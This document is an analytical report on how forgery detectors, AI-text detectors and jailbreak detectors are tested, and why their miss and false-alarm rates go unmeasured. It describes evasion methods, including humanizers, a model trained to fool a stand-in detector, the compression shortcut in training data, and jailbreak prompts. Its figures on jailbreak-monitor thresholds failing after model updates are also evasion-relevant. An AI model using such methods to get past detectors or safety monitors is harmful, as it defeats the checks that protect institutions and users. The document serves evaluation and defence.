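| Entry | F1, invented cards | F1, real documents | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
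| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| Hardik | 0.839 | 0.658 | 0.712 |
| Reagvis | 0.816 | 0.663 | 0.709 |
| TruFor (organisers' baseline) | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

Only these six teams beat TruFor, an existing detector of altered images that the organisers supplied. Sunlight, from Sun Yat-sen University, came third on the real documents but won overall because it was almost perfect on the invented cards. UAM-Biometrics did best on the real documents and scored higher on them than on the invented cards, despite the statement in the paper's text that every method scored lower on real documents. If the invented cards had counted for less than about 0.18 of the total score, UAM-Biometrics would have won, and with a weight of about 0.2, Incode would have won.

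Sunlight's fall in F1 from 0.991 to 0.719 cannot be read as an overstatement of 27 points, because F1 is not a detection rate. It depends on the mix of forged and genuine images and on which class counts as a hit. Korshunov and colleagues do not say which class they count. The test set in *FantasyID* has 1,085 forged images and 300 genuine ones. If forged images count as hits, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.88, ahead of four of the six teams. If genuine images count as hits, a detector that passed everything would get 0.36. Likewise, an F1 of 0.719 on the real documents could be respectable or only slightly better than flagging everything, depending on the share of forgeries, which the organisers don't report.

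The same confusion affects the headline result in *FantasyID*, a "false negative rate" of nearly 50% for four existing detectors. Because the positive class is genuine cards, this means that about half the genuine cards were wrongly flagged as forgeries, which would be called false positives for other detectors. The threshold was chosen on separate validation images to let 10% of the forgeries through.

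The test on invented cards was also quite similar to the training data. *FantasyID* reports that 786 of the test's 1,085 forgeries are new alterations of cards that competitors had for training. A detector could do well on those partly because it had been trained on the unaltered cards, whereas a bank would rarely have seen an applicant's genuine document before.

### What the forgers' tools changed

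The organisers altered the real documents in two ways. For some, they used the same face-swapping and text-replacement tools that had produced the training forgeries, without modifying them. Every leading entry still did worse on these documents than on the invented cards. Korshunov and colleagues attribute this to the change from clean captures to photographs taken with a hand-held camera. This part of the decline required no new forgery technique.

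To make the other forgeries, the organisers tuned a text-replacement tool on real documents and blended the edges of the new text into the background. None of the leading entries detected these forgeries better than chance. At chance, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so a bank that accepted false alarms on 10% of genuine documents would catch 10% of such forgeries.

This comparison can't establish whether the tuning and blending defeated the detectors, because the forgeries also differed in how much of the document they changed. The tuned forgeries changed a single field, such as a birth date or a surname, while some of the others replaced a whole portrait. A smaller alteration leaves less evidence whoever makes it. To separate the causes, the organisers would have to alter the same field on the same documents with and without tuning, and with and without blending.

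The text forgeries in the test on invented cards also came from a tuned tool, with extra processing to hide the edges, but most of the leading entries detected them well. Tuning and concealment therefore do not always defeat these detectors. Incode and UAM-Biometrics, the two leading entries that did poorly on those forgeries, did best on real documents. This suggests that the other teams' detectors had learned something that held for the invented cards but not for real ones.

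Sunlight found that the genuine images in the training data were JPEG files saved at quality 95, while the forged ones were saved at quality 75. A detector could therefore separate the two by measuring compression, without looking for signs of forgery. A criminal has no reason to leave that clue, and could remove it by accident by saving the file at a different quality.

It is unclear how much this shortcut affected the ranking. Sunlight recompressed its training images at random qualities between 70 and 100, which should have weakened the clue, though a second compression can leave traces of the first. The organisers do not report whether the hidden images had the same difference, or how the entries performed once that difference was removed. Compression may explain little of the winner's drop in score on real documents. But any score of 0.99 on organiser-made forgeries deserves this kind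 of check, because the organisers' software processes every fake and may mark them all in the same way.

Another team met a similar problem at PAN. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports that, in a task on AI reasoning, features tied to particular AI models separated the training texts strongly but never appeared in texts from outside the training domain. The team dropped all such features from its entry for detecting AI writing.

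### Copies held up to a camera

A fraudster can also photograph a printed copy of a card, a card shown on a screen, or a card with another face stuck on it. A separate series of competitions covers these fakes but not altered files sent directly. Its hidden test set contains 23,851 images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama.

The competition had two tracks in 2025. In the first, teams could train only on a shared set of 12,000 images of invented cards, while the second allowed any training data, including private collections. The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes and flags genuine cards equally often.

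| Entry | Equal error rate | False-alarm rate when it catches 99% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Best team in 2024 | 21.9% | 90.7% |
| Dragons (2025, shared data) | 11.3% | 61.0% |
| Incode (2025, any data) | 6.4% | 23.0% |
| Organisers' best baseline (2025, any data) | 6.1% | 23.6% |

The last row suggests that the large gain from 2024 to 2025 came more from the entry of a company with an image collection comparable to the organisers' than from better methods. Tapia and colleagues instead take the improvement since 2024 as a sign of progress. The organisers include Facephi, an identity-verification company, and their baseline was trained on about 268,000 private images. The same configuration had easily beaten every team in 2024. In 2025 Incode, which sells identity checks and trained on about 218,000 images, only matched it.

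Even with the winning detector, a bank that wanted to catch 99% of these fakes would wrongly flag 2,300 of every 10,000 honest applicants. The result might be worse in use, because the organisers worked out each threshold from the test images, while a bank has to set its threshold beforehand. DeepID is stricter in this respect because it uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, and on the invented cards every leading entry except Sunlight's needed a different one to do well. DeepID's ranking therefore depends partly on how well each entry's scores suit the fixed threshold, which these error rates don't reflect.

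The two tracks may not be strictly comparable either. The tables list 8,000 genuine test images for the first track and 5,000 for the second, but 3,000 fewer prints for the first. Perhaps the organisers counted cards printed on plastic as genuine in the first track and as fakes in the second, since such cards are labelled genuine in the shared training data.

The series has grown quickly. Its third edition drew more than 100 models from 63 teams, according to Facephi's *Joint Research Against Document Fraud in Identity Documents* (2026). Both tracks again shared a hidden test set, according to the contest page, IJCB PAD ID-Card (2026). Incode (2026) won both. The ranking shows that Incode did better than the other entrants on the organisers' fakes, but it doesn't measure what share of real fraud Incode catches, so it can't support the company's claim that the win confirms what its customers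 see in production. In DeepID the year before, every entry, including Incode's, was no better than chance on the tuned forgeries.

Microblink, the verification company that organised FREUID, tried to cover both routes. It made forgeries with AI editing tools, printed some of them and photographed the prints, which hides digital traces that many detectors rely on. It also altered printed cards by hand. The seven document types come from Asia and Africa, which earlier sets had mostly neglected. One of FREUID's measures is the share of forgeries missed at the threshold where 1% of genuine documents are wrongly flagged, which is close to the figure a bank needs. D'elia's review of July 2026 gives the number of entries but no scores, so it doesn't show whether the harder forgeries lowered detection rates.

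Microblink's *The Fraud Benchmarking Problem* (2026) cites attackers who adapt and experiment as a reason for the FREUID contest, but the contest is a static test.

### Contests with writers on the other side

Since 2024, PAN has run its detection task jointly with ELOQUENT, a sister contest whose participants have AI models write texts meant to pass as human. PAN participants build detectors to catch those texts. The joint task is called Voight-Kampff, after the test for artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

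The writers can't query the competing detectors before submitting, so their texts are evasive samples and not adaptive attacks. Still, people other than the developers have tried to beat these detectors, which is not the case in DeepID and FREUID.

Detectors easily caught the evasive texts in the 2024 round, when they received texts in pairs with exactly one human text in each. In 2025 they had to judge each text alone. *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 24 detectors and ten sets of evasive texts (the abstract says 13), with 22 texts in each set. Averaged over all the detectors, the miss rate ranged from 8% for the easiest set to 63% for the hardest. Two sets were above 60%, two were between 40% and 50%, and the other six were below 30%. Some of the rise in misses since 2024 must come from the harder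 task rather than from better evasion.

Detectors also differed widely around the average. Most scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on the ELOQUENT texts, where 1 is perfect, but the winning detector, by Dominik Macko, did well on them. Across all parts of the hidden test, Macko's detector missed an average of 1.8% of AI texts and flagged 0.6% of human ones. The best evasive texts would have been a much more serious problem for someone using a typical entry than for someone using Macko's.

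Macko's worst result was a miss rate of 42% on texts that the organisers had put through a paraphrasing tool. But the tool often produced strings of stray punctuation, and sometimes only random fragments. A reader would reject such texts, as with garbled output from a humanizer, so counting them as successful evasion makes the detector look worse than it is.

The detectors flagged 15% of ELOQUENT's 22 human texts on average. Two texts could account for at most 9 percentage points of that, so Bevendorff and colleagues are wrong to attribute all of it to an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. One detector flagged every human text in the whole test, which by itself adds about 4 points to the average.

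PAN's simplest baseline, which counts words and short phrases, gives a rough measure of how far a score can fall on hidden data. PAN's task page includes sample output with scores that match this baseline's. That output shows 27 misses among the 2,312 AI texts in the validation set, a detection rate of 98.8%. On the hidden 2025 test, the baseline's detection rate averaged 90.7%, about 8 points lower, and its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 11%. The drop may be larger than usual because the baseline's vocabulary came from the validation texts.

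In 2026, PAN told the AI models to imitate particular human authors and added surprises to the hidden test, but kept the same kinds of text. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) reports a score of 0.974 for the second-place entry. Macko won the year before with 0.989. Both scores average five measures, including AUC and F1, but the tests differed, so the small decrease doesn't show that detection got worse.

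On the writers' side, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) report in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* that detectors retrained on imitations of the best 2025 entry missed at most 2.5% of such imitations. They then entered new kinds of text and took the top five places. Evasive texts thus go out of date as quickly as other fixed collections once developers can train on them.

Another team's results show how much feedback from a detector matters. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, had no access to the competing detectors, so they built a stand-in detector and trained a model to evade it. When the model had up to ten tries at each text, 65 of 66 texts (98.5%) passed the stand-in, compared with 39 (59%) when it had one try. The same model ranked only sixth against the real detectors.

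Reporting only the 98.5% would greatly exaggerate the threat to a detector that the attacker can't query. The texts also became shorter and more repetitive, and the training did not reward quality, so some might have been of little use to anyone who needed a good essay.

### Prizes and real offenders

Prizes affect who takes part. FREUID offered $6,000 in total and required winners to release their code. A company that sells a detector has little reason to publish it for a first prize of $3,000, so the ranking mainly covers open methods. The identity-card contest let companies keep their code and data, and private data collections made a large difference there. A bank's detector could be considerably better than FREUID's winner, or worse if the bank bought it years ago.

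Writers and forgers in a contest work under different conditions from offenders. ELOQUENT's participants submit their texts and wait, whereas a student can run an essay through a public detector and revise it. LLMail-Inject gave its attackers that kind of feedback, along with prizes, so their conditions were closer to those of a persistent offender. Motivation also differs. Only five of the 49 people or teams that registered for ELOQUENT's task in 2025 submitted anything. Fraudsters who expect to steal thousands of pounds may try harder, although they also risk prison.

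A bank's other checks may still catch a forged identity document that passes the detector. Banks typically compare the document's portrait with a selfie, and may check its details against other records, so they might still reject a forged birth date that fools every entry in the DeepID contest. A detector's miss rate in such a contest is therefore an upper limit on the share of these forgeries that would succeed at a bank using the same detector, provided the forgeries the bank receives resemble the organisers'.

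Scores on hidden test sets may be too low or too high to reflect how detectors perform against real misuse. DeepID's organisers tuned their text tool on private images of real documents. Few forgers have such a collection, though a group that buys stolen identity documents might, so the chance-level result could be too pessimistic for ordinary criminals. Scores could also be too optimistic, because the organisers can include only the forgeries they think of and nobody in the contest can try again after a rejection.

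The organisers also choose the mix of forgeries. A bank can reweight the detection rate to its own mix only if the organisers publish a rate for each kind of forgery and the bank has some idea how common each kind is among its applicants.

Testing on fakes already in circulation would help with that. The Deepfake Detection Challenge included internet videos in its hidden test, and *WildAIGC-Bench* shows that researchers can collect fakes from the news. Forged identity documents are harder to collect, because privacy law limits what a bank can share and a successful forgery may never be discovered. DeepID's hidden test used real documents, but its organisers made the forgeries. The organisers of the identity-card contest and FREUID also made their own.

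## Detectors in use: what the records show and what they miss

Competition organisers know which documents are forged because they made the forgeries. A school, journal or bank lacks this information and usually investigates only the items that its detector flags, so its records show confirmed cases and false alarms but almost no misses.

Suppose a university runs a detector on 100,000 essays. The detector flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm that 900 of those are AI-written. The detector may have missed only a few AI-written essays among the other 99,000, or it may have missed thousands, and the record would be the same in both cases.

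| | Few misses | Many misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flags | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 |
| AI-written essays not flagged | 10 | 900 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Detection rate | 98.9% | 50% |

The university can work out the precision from its own files, but not the detection rate, because nobody has counted the AI-written essays among the 99,000 that passed.

Complaints don't show how often detectors miss AI writing. People who think a detector has wrongly accused them often object, but a student who got an AI essay through has no reason to report it. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes writers who objected. This imbalance in complaints can influence how a company adjusts its detector. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI checks to about 16,000 institutions, changed its detection logic in May 2023 after customers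 raised concerns about false alarms, and in July 2024 it stopped showing scores from 1% to 19%, according to the release notes in its *AI writing detection model*. Both changes may have been sensible, but if they also increased misses, those misses would have led to few complaints.

### Checking a sample of unflagged items

The university could investigate a random sample of the essays that passed. If the detector had missed 900 AI-written essays, a sample of 500 would contain four or five of them on average, and the chance of finding none would be only about 1%. If it had missed only 10, the sample would probably contain none.

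If the university checks 500 unflagged essays and finds none written by AI, the true share of AI-written essays among those unflagged could still be up to about 0.6%, or roughly 590 misses. The result therefore shows only that the detection rate is probably above 60%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 95%, the university would have to check about 6,300 unflagged essays and find none written by AI.

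The reviewers also have to recognise AI writing without the detector's help. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at a US public policy programme to judge 100 application essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI-written. Measured against GPTZero's labels, the officers had an AUC of 0.70. The published percentages imply that they leaned towards "AI" for about 71% of the essays GPTZero had labelled AI and 33% of those it had labelled human. Reviewers with those rates would suspect about three of the AI-written essays in the sample of 500, along with about 165 human ones. (Some of the essays that GPTZero labelled human may have been its own misses, in which case the officers were better than these figures suggest.)

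Drafts, version histories and conversations with the student are stronger evidence, but they take much more time to examine. Part of the sample has to come from the lowest-scoring essays, because Pangram scored humanized essays close to zero on average in the Notre Dame study. Checking only essays that scored just below the threshold would save effort, but it would find borderline cases and few humanized ones.

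### Planting known cases

An operator can also submit items of known origin and count how many the detector flags. Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin, some written entirely by AI and others partly by people. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), the results suggest that such tools may overstate minor AI use and understate heavier use.

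Planted cases measure the detection rate only for the kinds of case the operator plants. A white paper by Turnitin (2024) compares the company's first detection model, launched in April 2023, with its replacement from December 2023. Turnitin flags a document if more than 20% of its sentences score above a threshold chosen for each model.

| Test documents | Detection rate, first model | Detection rate, second model |
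|---|---|---|
| Standard mix of AI and part-AI text | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| AI text altered by a paraphrasing tool | 51.7% | 78.3% |
| Text from GPT-4 | 39.7% | 76.8% |
| Text from Llama-2 | 99.4% | 99.2% |

A school that planted only documents like those in the standard mix would have seen a gain of just over one point. It would not have known that the first model missed about half of the paraphrased texts and 60% of those from GPT-4.

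Some known cases of AI use come from authors who disclose it. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 40% of the medical papers that acknowledged using a language model. Some authors of the other 60% may have used the model for only a few sentences, so those papers were not necessarily misses. People who disclose AI use also have little reason to disguise it, so the 40% does not show how well the detector handles evasive samples. Disclosures are also rare. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) found them in about 0.1% of 164,579 journal papers, or roughly 165.

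### Comparing two detectors

In capture-recapture, ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging and releasing the animals from one catch, then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Operators can use the same method with two detectors in place of the two catches.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of true cases that each detector finds, and m the number that both find. If the detectors work independently, the first one's detection rate on the second one's cases, m/n₂, is also its rate on all cases. The total number of true cases is then

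N = n₁n₂ / m.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies this to two text classifiers that searched a sample of 2,000 prediction markets for a particular type. One matched keywords and flagged 49 markets. The other judged meaning and flagged 56, and 30 were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 91 markets, with or without a standard correction for small samples, and the 95% interval is 78 to 104. The classifiers found 75 between them, so about 16 were on neither list.

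The estimate is too low if the two detectors tend to miss the same cases. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-written essays, 300 of them humanized. Two detectors each catch 90% of the plain essays and 4% of the humanized ones, and within each group their errors are independent. Each detector catches 642 essays, with 567 caught by both, so the formula gives an estimated total of 727. Together the detectors catch 717 different essays, so the university would conclude that only 10 escaped both, when the true number is 283.

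The detectors in this example are uncorrelated within each group. The bias arises because both are good at one kind of essay and bad at the other. This seems realistic, since Pangram and GPTZero both missed nearly all the humanized text at Notre Dame. Karr and colleagues also found that the correlation between the two detectors' scores on the recent abstracts fell from 0.74 before humanizing to 0.19 after. This low correlation doesn't remove the bias if the operator's records mix plain and humanized texts, though it might make the detectors look independent enough for capture-recapture.

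Genre can have a similar effect. In Epoch AI's June 2026 test, Pangram missed 30 of 297 imitations and GPTZero missed 32. Most of each detector's misses were scientific passages. Even if their misses were independent within each genre, both would miss about six of the same passages on average, compared with about three if their misses were independent across the whole set.

An operator can't estimate the correlation between two detectors from their results without adding an assumption. The results give three counts (cases found by both, only by the first and only by the second), but there are four unknowns: the total number of cases, the two detection rates and the correlation. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) runs into the same problem with a model of two dependent sources, which has more parameters than there are observed counts.

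False alarms raise the estimate, because two detectors rarely make the same ones. If the 1,000 AI-written essays are mixed with 10,000 human ones, and each detector wrongly flags a different 1% or so of the human essays, the formula gives about 969. That is close to the true total only because the false alarms nearly cancel out the error that lowers the estimate. Someone has to confirm that the flagged essays are AI-written before using the formula.

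*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes how to guarantee that the two sources are independent by making the second a random sample of the whole population, drawn after the first is complete. A university would have to investigate randomly chosen essays whether or not the detector had flagged them, so capture-recapture would no longer save the work of checking unflagged essays.

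### Finding misses later

Some misses are discovered because the victim reports them. Cardholders report stolen money, though not always, and often weeks later. An AI-written essay rarely has a victim who would notice, but published writing can still be checked later. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) describes running Pangram on four other stories that had won awards that year. The results suggested that two of them were heavily AI-assisted.

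A better detector can also find text that an older one missed. Turnitin added detection of humanizers, which it calls AI bypassers, on 27 August 2025, and updated its model to catch more AI text in October 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't rescore old essays unless someone resubmits them. A university could resubmit a random sample of essays from early 2025 and count how many the current version newly flags. Minus false alarms, that number would be a minimum for the earlier misses, because it would leave out any humanized essays that the current version also misses.

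### Screening at conferences and journals

The AI conference NeurIPS has given an unusually detailed account of screening submissions for AI text. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, required authors to write the papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. The chairs ran the detector Pangram 3.3.2 on 969 submissions. Pangram splits a paper into passages and flags each passage that it estimates has a probability above 0.75 of containing AI text. The paper's score is the share of its passages flagged.

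NeurIPS (2026) reports that 28.2% of the papers scored 100% with the default passages of 250 to 350 words. The chairs worried that a small amount of AI text might get a long passage flagged, so they switched to passages of about 100 words.

| Score with 100-word passages | Further condition | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 0.8 or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above 0.8, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected |
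| 0.5 or more | Authors denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 | Rejected |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | 123 | Authors asked for evidence |

The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) outright, but that figure does not measure how many authors broke the rule. About 600 papers scored at least 0.5, and the chairs took no action on roughly half of them. Under the rules in the table, those papers must have scored below 0.8 and come from authors who had declared some AI use. Some of these authors may have followed the rule, while others may have avoided rejection by declaring AI use without saying how much.

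To estimate the miss rate, the chairs tested 10 position papers that they had ChatGPT write. All 10 scored 100% with the default passages. With shorter passages, all 10 scored at least 0.7, but only seven reached 0.9. Outright rejection on score alone would therefore have missed 30% of these papers, though some of the other three might have received a request for evidence. With only 10 papers, the true detection rate at 0.9 could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The papers were also a convenience sample, so the test doesn't show how a humanized paper would score.

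The evidence is better that the screening produced few false alarms on human writing. None of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, scored 50% or more with the default passages. The chairs also found that Pangram flagged none of the passages that GPT-5.5 had edited in permitted ways, such as proofreading. But they started from only 10 human passages, so the true flag rate for any one kind of edit could be as high as about 30%. The Notre Dame study found much higher flag rates on abstracts that Gemini had revised more freely.

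Authors who received a request for evidence could submit a version history showing their work before and after they used AI. These histories may have uncovered false alarms. Asking a random sample of unflagged authors for the same evidence could have uncovered misses, but the chairs did not do so.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that if violations are rare, even a strong detector will flag more authors who followed the rules than authors who broke them. A detector that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of compliant authors will do this when fewer than about 1.1% of authors break the rule. Violations were probably far more common than that in the position-paper track. But if every compliant author had used AI in permitted ways, and the detector flagged 20% of them, the threshold would rise to about 18%.

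They also point out a kind of misuse that no text detector can find. A reviewer who pastes a confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot breaks most conferences' rules, even if the reviewer then writes the whole review unaided. A reviewer who drafts a full assessment and has a model correct the English usually breaks no rules but is more likely to be flagged.

Detectors have found AI text elsewhere in academic publishing, but how much they missed is similarly uncertain. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, the detector flagged 11.2% of articles published in March 2025, compared with at most 2.2% in any month before generative AI tools became popular. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) used a detector trained only on reviews that DeepSeek Reasoner generated with one fixed prompting method. The researchers say their figures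 probably underestimate AI-assisted reviewing, and it is unclear how well the detector works on reviews written with other models.

### Student essays and applications

Isley and colleagues also ran GPTZero's model 3.9 on the essays from 7,462 applications to the public policy programme, submitted between 2020 and 2025. They counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero labelled it that way with high confidence. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one such essay, even though the programme banned AI and every applicant had signed a statement of compliance. GPTZero flagged about 0.8% of those who applied before ChatGPT's release, which serves as a check on false alarms.

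The researchers had no similar check on misses and say they can't meaningfully estimate how many there were. They cite Jabarian and Imas as evidence that GPTZero misses little text written entirely by AI. That is reassuring for unaltered AI text but not for humanized text, so the 56% is best read as a minimum.

Turnitin's figures cover far more essays but are harder to compare over time. Prothero (2024), in *New Data Reveal How Many Students Are Using AI to Cheat*, reported that Turnitin had found some AI use in about 10% of more than 200 million assignments, and mostly AI text in 3%. These shares had barely changed since the previous August. AI use could have levelled off, or students could have moved to tools the detector was worse at catching.

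If p is the share of AI-written documents, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the detector flags a share pD + (1 − p)F of all documents. An operator who knows D and F can therefore estimate

p = (share flagged − F) / (D − F).

Turnitin's first model wrongly flagged 0.7% of student papers from before 2019. If it flagged 10% of documents and caught 89.8% of AI-written ones, as on the standard test, about 10% of documents were AI-written. If it caught only 39.7%, as it did for GPT-4, about 24% were. The true share for 2023 was probably between the two, because students used a mix of models. Humanized essays could push that share higher.

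Turnitin (2026) reports that 14.8% of English-language submissions between October 2025 and February 2026 had at least 80% AI writing, up from 3.3% between April and August 2023. The increase partly reflects better detection, because the company used its original detector for the earlier figure and its latest version for the later one. But even if the original detector had caught only 40% of such submissions and the latest caught all of them, better detection would explain only a 2.5-fold increase, and the reported share rose about 4.5-fold. This calculation is rough because the 40% comes from a test with a different cut-off, but it suggests that AI use itself grew considerably.

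Differences between countries are also ambiguous. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports that 19.4% of university submissions in the United States scored above 80%, compared with 9.8% in Britain and 10.2% in Australia. British and Australian students may rely less on AI, as the title suggests, or they may be better at hiding it. The American figure is based on 33 million submissions, but a larger sample wouldn't settle the question, because every humanized essay that passes the detector is counted as human.

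Since August 2025, Turnitin's reports to teachers have shown how much of the flagged text a humanizer may have altered. A total across all schools would be useful evidence about evasion, but neither of Turnitin's 2026 announcements includes one. Its release notes also don't give a detection rate for humanized text.

OpenAI's earlier detector had a much lower published score. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) gives a detection rate of 26% and a false-alarm rate of 9% on a deliberately difficult set of English texts. At those rates, if one text in ten were AI-written, only about a quarter of flags would be correct. OpenAI released the classifier in January 2023, partly to find out whether an imperfect tool was useful, and withdrew it on 20 July because of its low accuracy. OpenAI had published the poor scores at launch and gave no detection rate from use, so the withdrawal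 is not evidence that performance fell after release.

### How common evasion is

Many people who break rules on AI use seem to make little effort to hide it. At the public policy programme, at most 44% of applicants in 2025 could have used AI without being flagged. Even if all of them had, GPTZero would have caught more than half of the applicants who submitted AI-written essays. The high flag rates in the NeurIPS track also suggest that many authors submitted AI text without disguising it effectively.

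These results may not apply where people expect their writing to be checked. The public policy programme did not screen essays with a detector, so its applicants had less reason to pay for a humanizer. The same calculation is much less informative when a detector flags fewer items. If Turnitin flags 19.4% of American university essays as mostly AI, up to 80.6% could in principle be undetected and mostly AI.

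An operator can use the number of evasive cases among confirmed flags to estimate how common evasion is only if it knows what share of evasive cases the detector catches. Suppose a detector catches 99% of plain AI essays, and investigators find signs of a humanizer in 1% of all the AI essays it catches. If the detector catches half of the humanized essays, about 2% of all AI essays are humanized. If it catches 4% of the humanized essays, about 20% are. A count of a humanizer company's users would not show how common evasion is either, since some people sign up and never submit a rewritten text, while others use the tool on writing that nobody will check.

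AI companies face the same problem when they look for misuse of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns and scams. Such reports can cover only the operations that a company noticed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), only one of the cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Offenders may rarely have used those models, or Anthropic may rarely have detected it when they did.

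The cases that a company studies in detail are only some of those it detects. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those for which it had enough information to assess the attackers' techniques. Attackers who concealed their purpose well or were banned early probably left less information, so they may be underrepresented.

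An offender can also divide the work so that no single company sees all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly found people using several AI models for one operation. One group, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is seldom confined to one platform. Using several models makes misuse harder to detect, though people may do it because each model is good at different things rather than to evade detection.

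Older evidence from phishing supports the view that offenders use simple methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) found that real phishers relied on such methods rather than the calculated alterations common in research. But simple methods can still be effective. A humanizer takes no technical skill to use, so detection rates may not be high even when offenders make little effort.

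AI may also make skilled evasion more common. CyberScoop (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. If AI tools also help people get past detectors, older evidence about how hard offenders try will become less useful.

The evidence that most offenders make little effort to evade detection is strongest where they don't expect a detector, as in the admissions study. Where people know about the detector and have a lot to lose, a low count of evasive cases could mean either that few people try to evade it or that most who try succeed. A random check of unflagged items could help show which is true, but neither the NeurIPS chairs nor Isley and colleagues did one.

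## Building a test that predicts performance in use

Operators rarely learn what their detectors miss, so they depend on tests they run beforehand. A test can go wrong before it includes any fakes or attacks, because testers normally set the threshold on innocent items, which can be convenience samples too.

### Whether a false-alarm limit holds

To limit false alarms to 5%, a tester scores a collection of innocent items and sets the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. The limit holds in use only if innocent items there get similar scores.

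*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often jailbreak detectors flag innocent prompts. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make an AI model produce something it would normally refuse, and these detectors read the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. The researchers set each detector's threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for 5% false alarms. They then ran the detectors on innocent prompts that people had sent to chatbots. The September 2026 release of one detector, MTK, wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on which of four AI models it was reading.

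The table shows detection rates for four detectors applied to Llama-2, averaged over 12 families of attack. For the last two columns, the researchers set the threshold using prompts from real users, again aiming for 5%.

| Detector | False alarms, curated threshold | Detection rate, curated threshold | False alarms, real-user threshold | Detection rate, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
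| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

A buyer could not rely on MTK both to catch 96.5% of attacks and to keep false alarms at 5%. Changing the innocent prompts also moved MTK from first place to third among the detectors.

Chance explains little of MTK's excess false alarms. A threshold set on only 200 prompts to give 5% false alarms could easily give 7% or 8%, but the researchers calculate that it would rarely give more than about 9%. Setting MTK's threshold on the same number of real-user prompts gave fewer false alarms than setting it on Dolly. One cause of the excess is that MTK and the linear probe use Dolly prompts as examples of innocent text, so they score other Dolly prompts as especially innocent.

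Averages over attack families can hide large gaps. With the real-user threshold, MTK caught only 11.4% of one family on Llama-2, despite an AUC of 0.942 for that family. The scores were bunched just below the cut-off, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught all of it, with false alarms at 7.6% instead of 5.4%. A tester should therefore report detection at several false-alarm limits for each kind of attack. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the four detectors averaged more than 42% detection on any AI model. The attackers had not tried to evade these particular detectors, so adaptive attacks could lower the rates further.

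A threshold can also stop working after the language model is updated. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) built simple detectors that read a language model's internal activity and set them to flag 1% of innocent prompts. They then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the detectors or thresholds. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

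The largest rise in false alarms was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. The AUC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. The detection rate rose from 40% to 79%, so someone who checked only detection would have thought the update had improved the detector. In the comparison where false alarms fell, the detection rate dropped from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC.

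Eight of the ten large rises came from a group of nine comparisons, most of which involved turning a base model into an assistant, a bigger change than most operators would face. The other two came from the remaining nine comparisons, which mostly involved updates to existing assistants. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the size of the change may not fully explain the difference.

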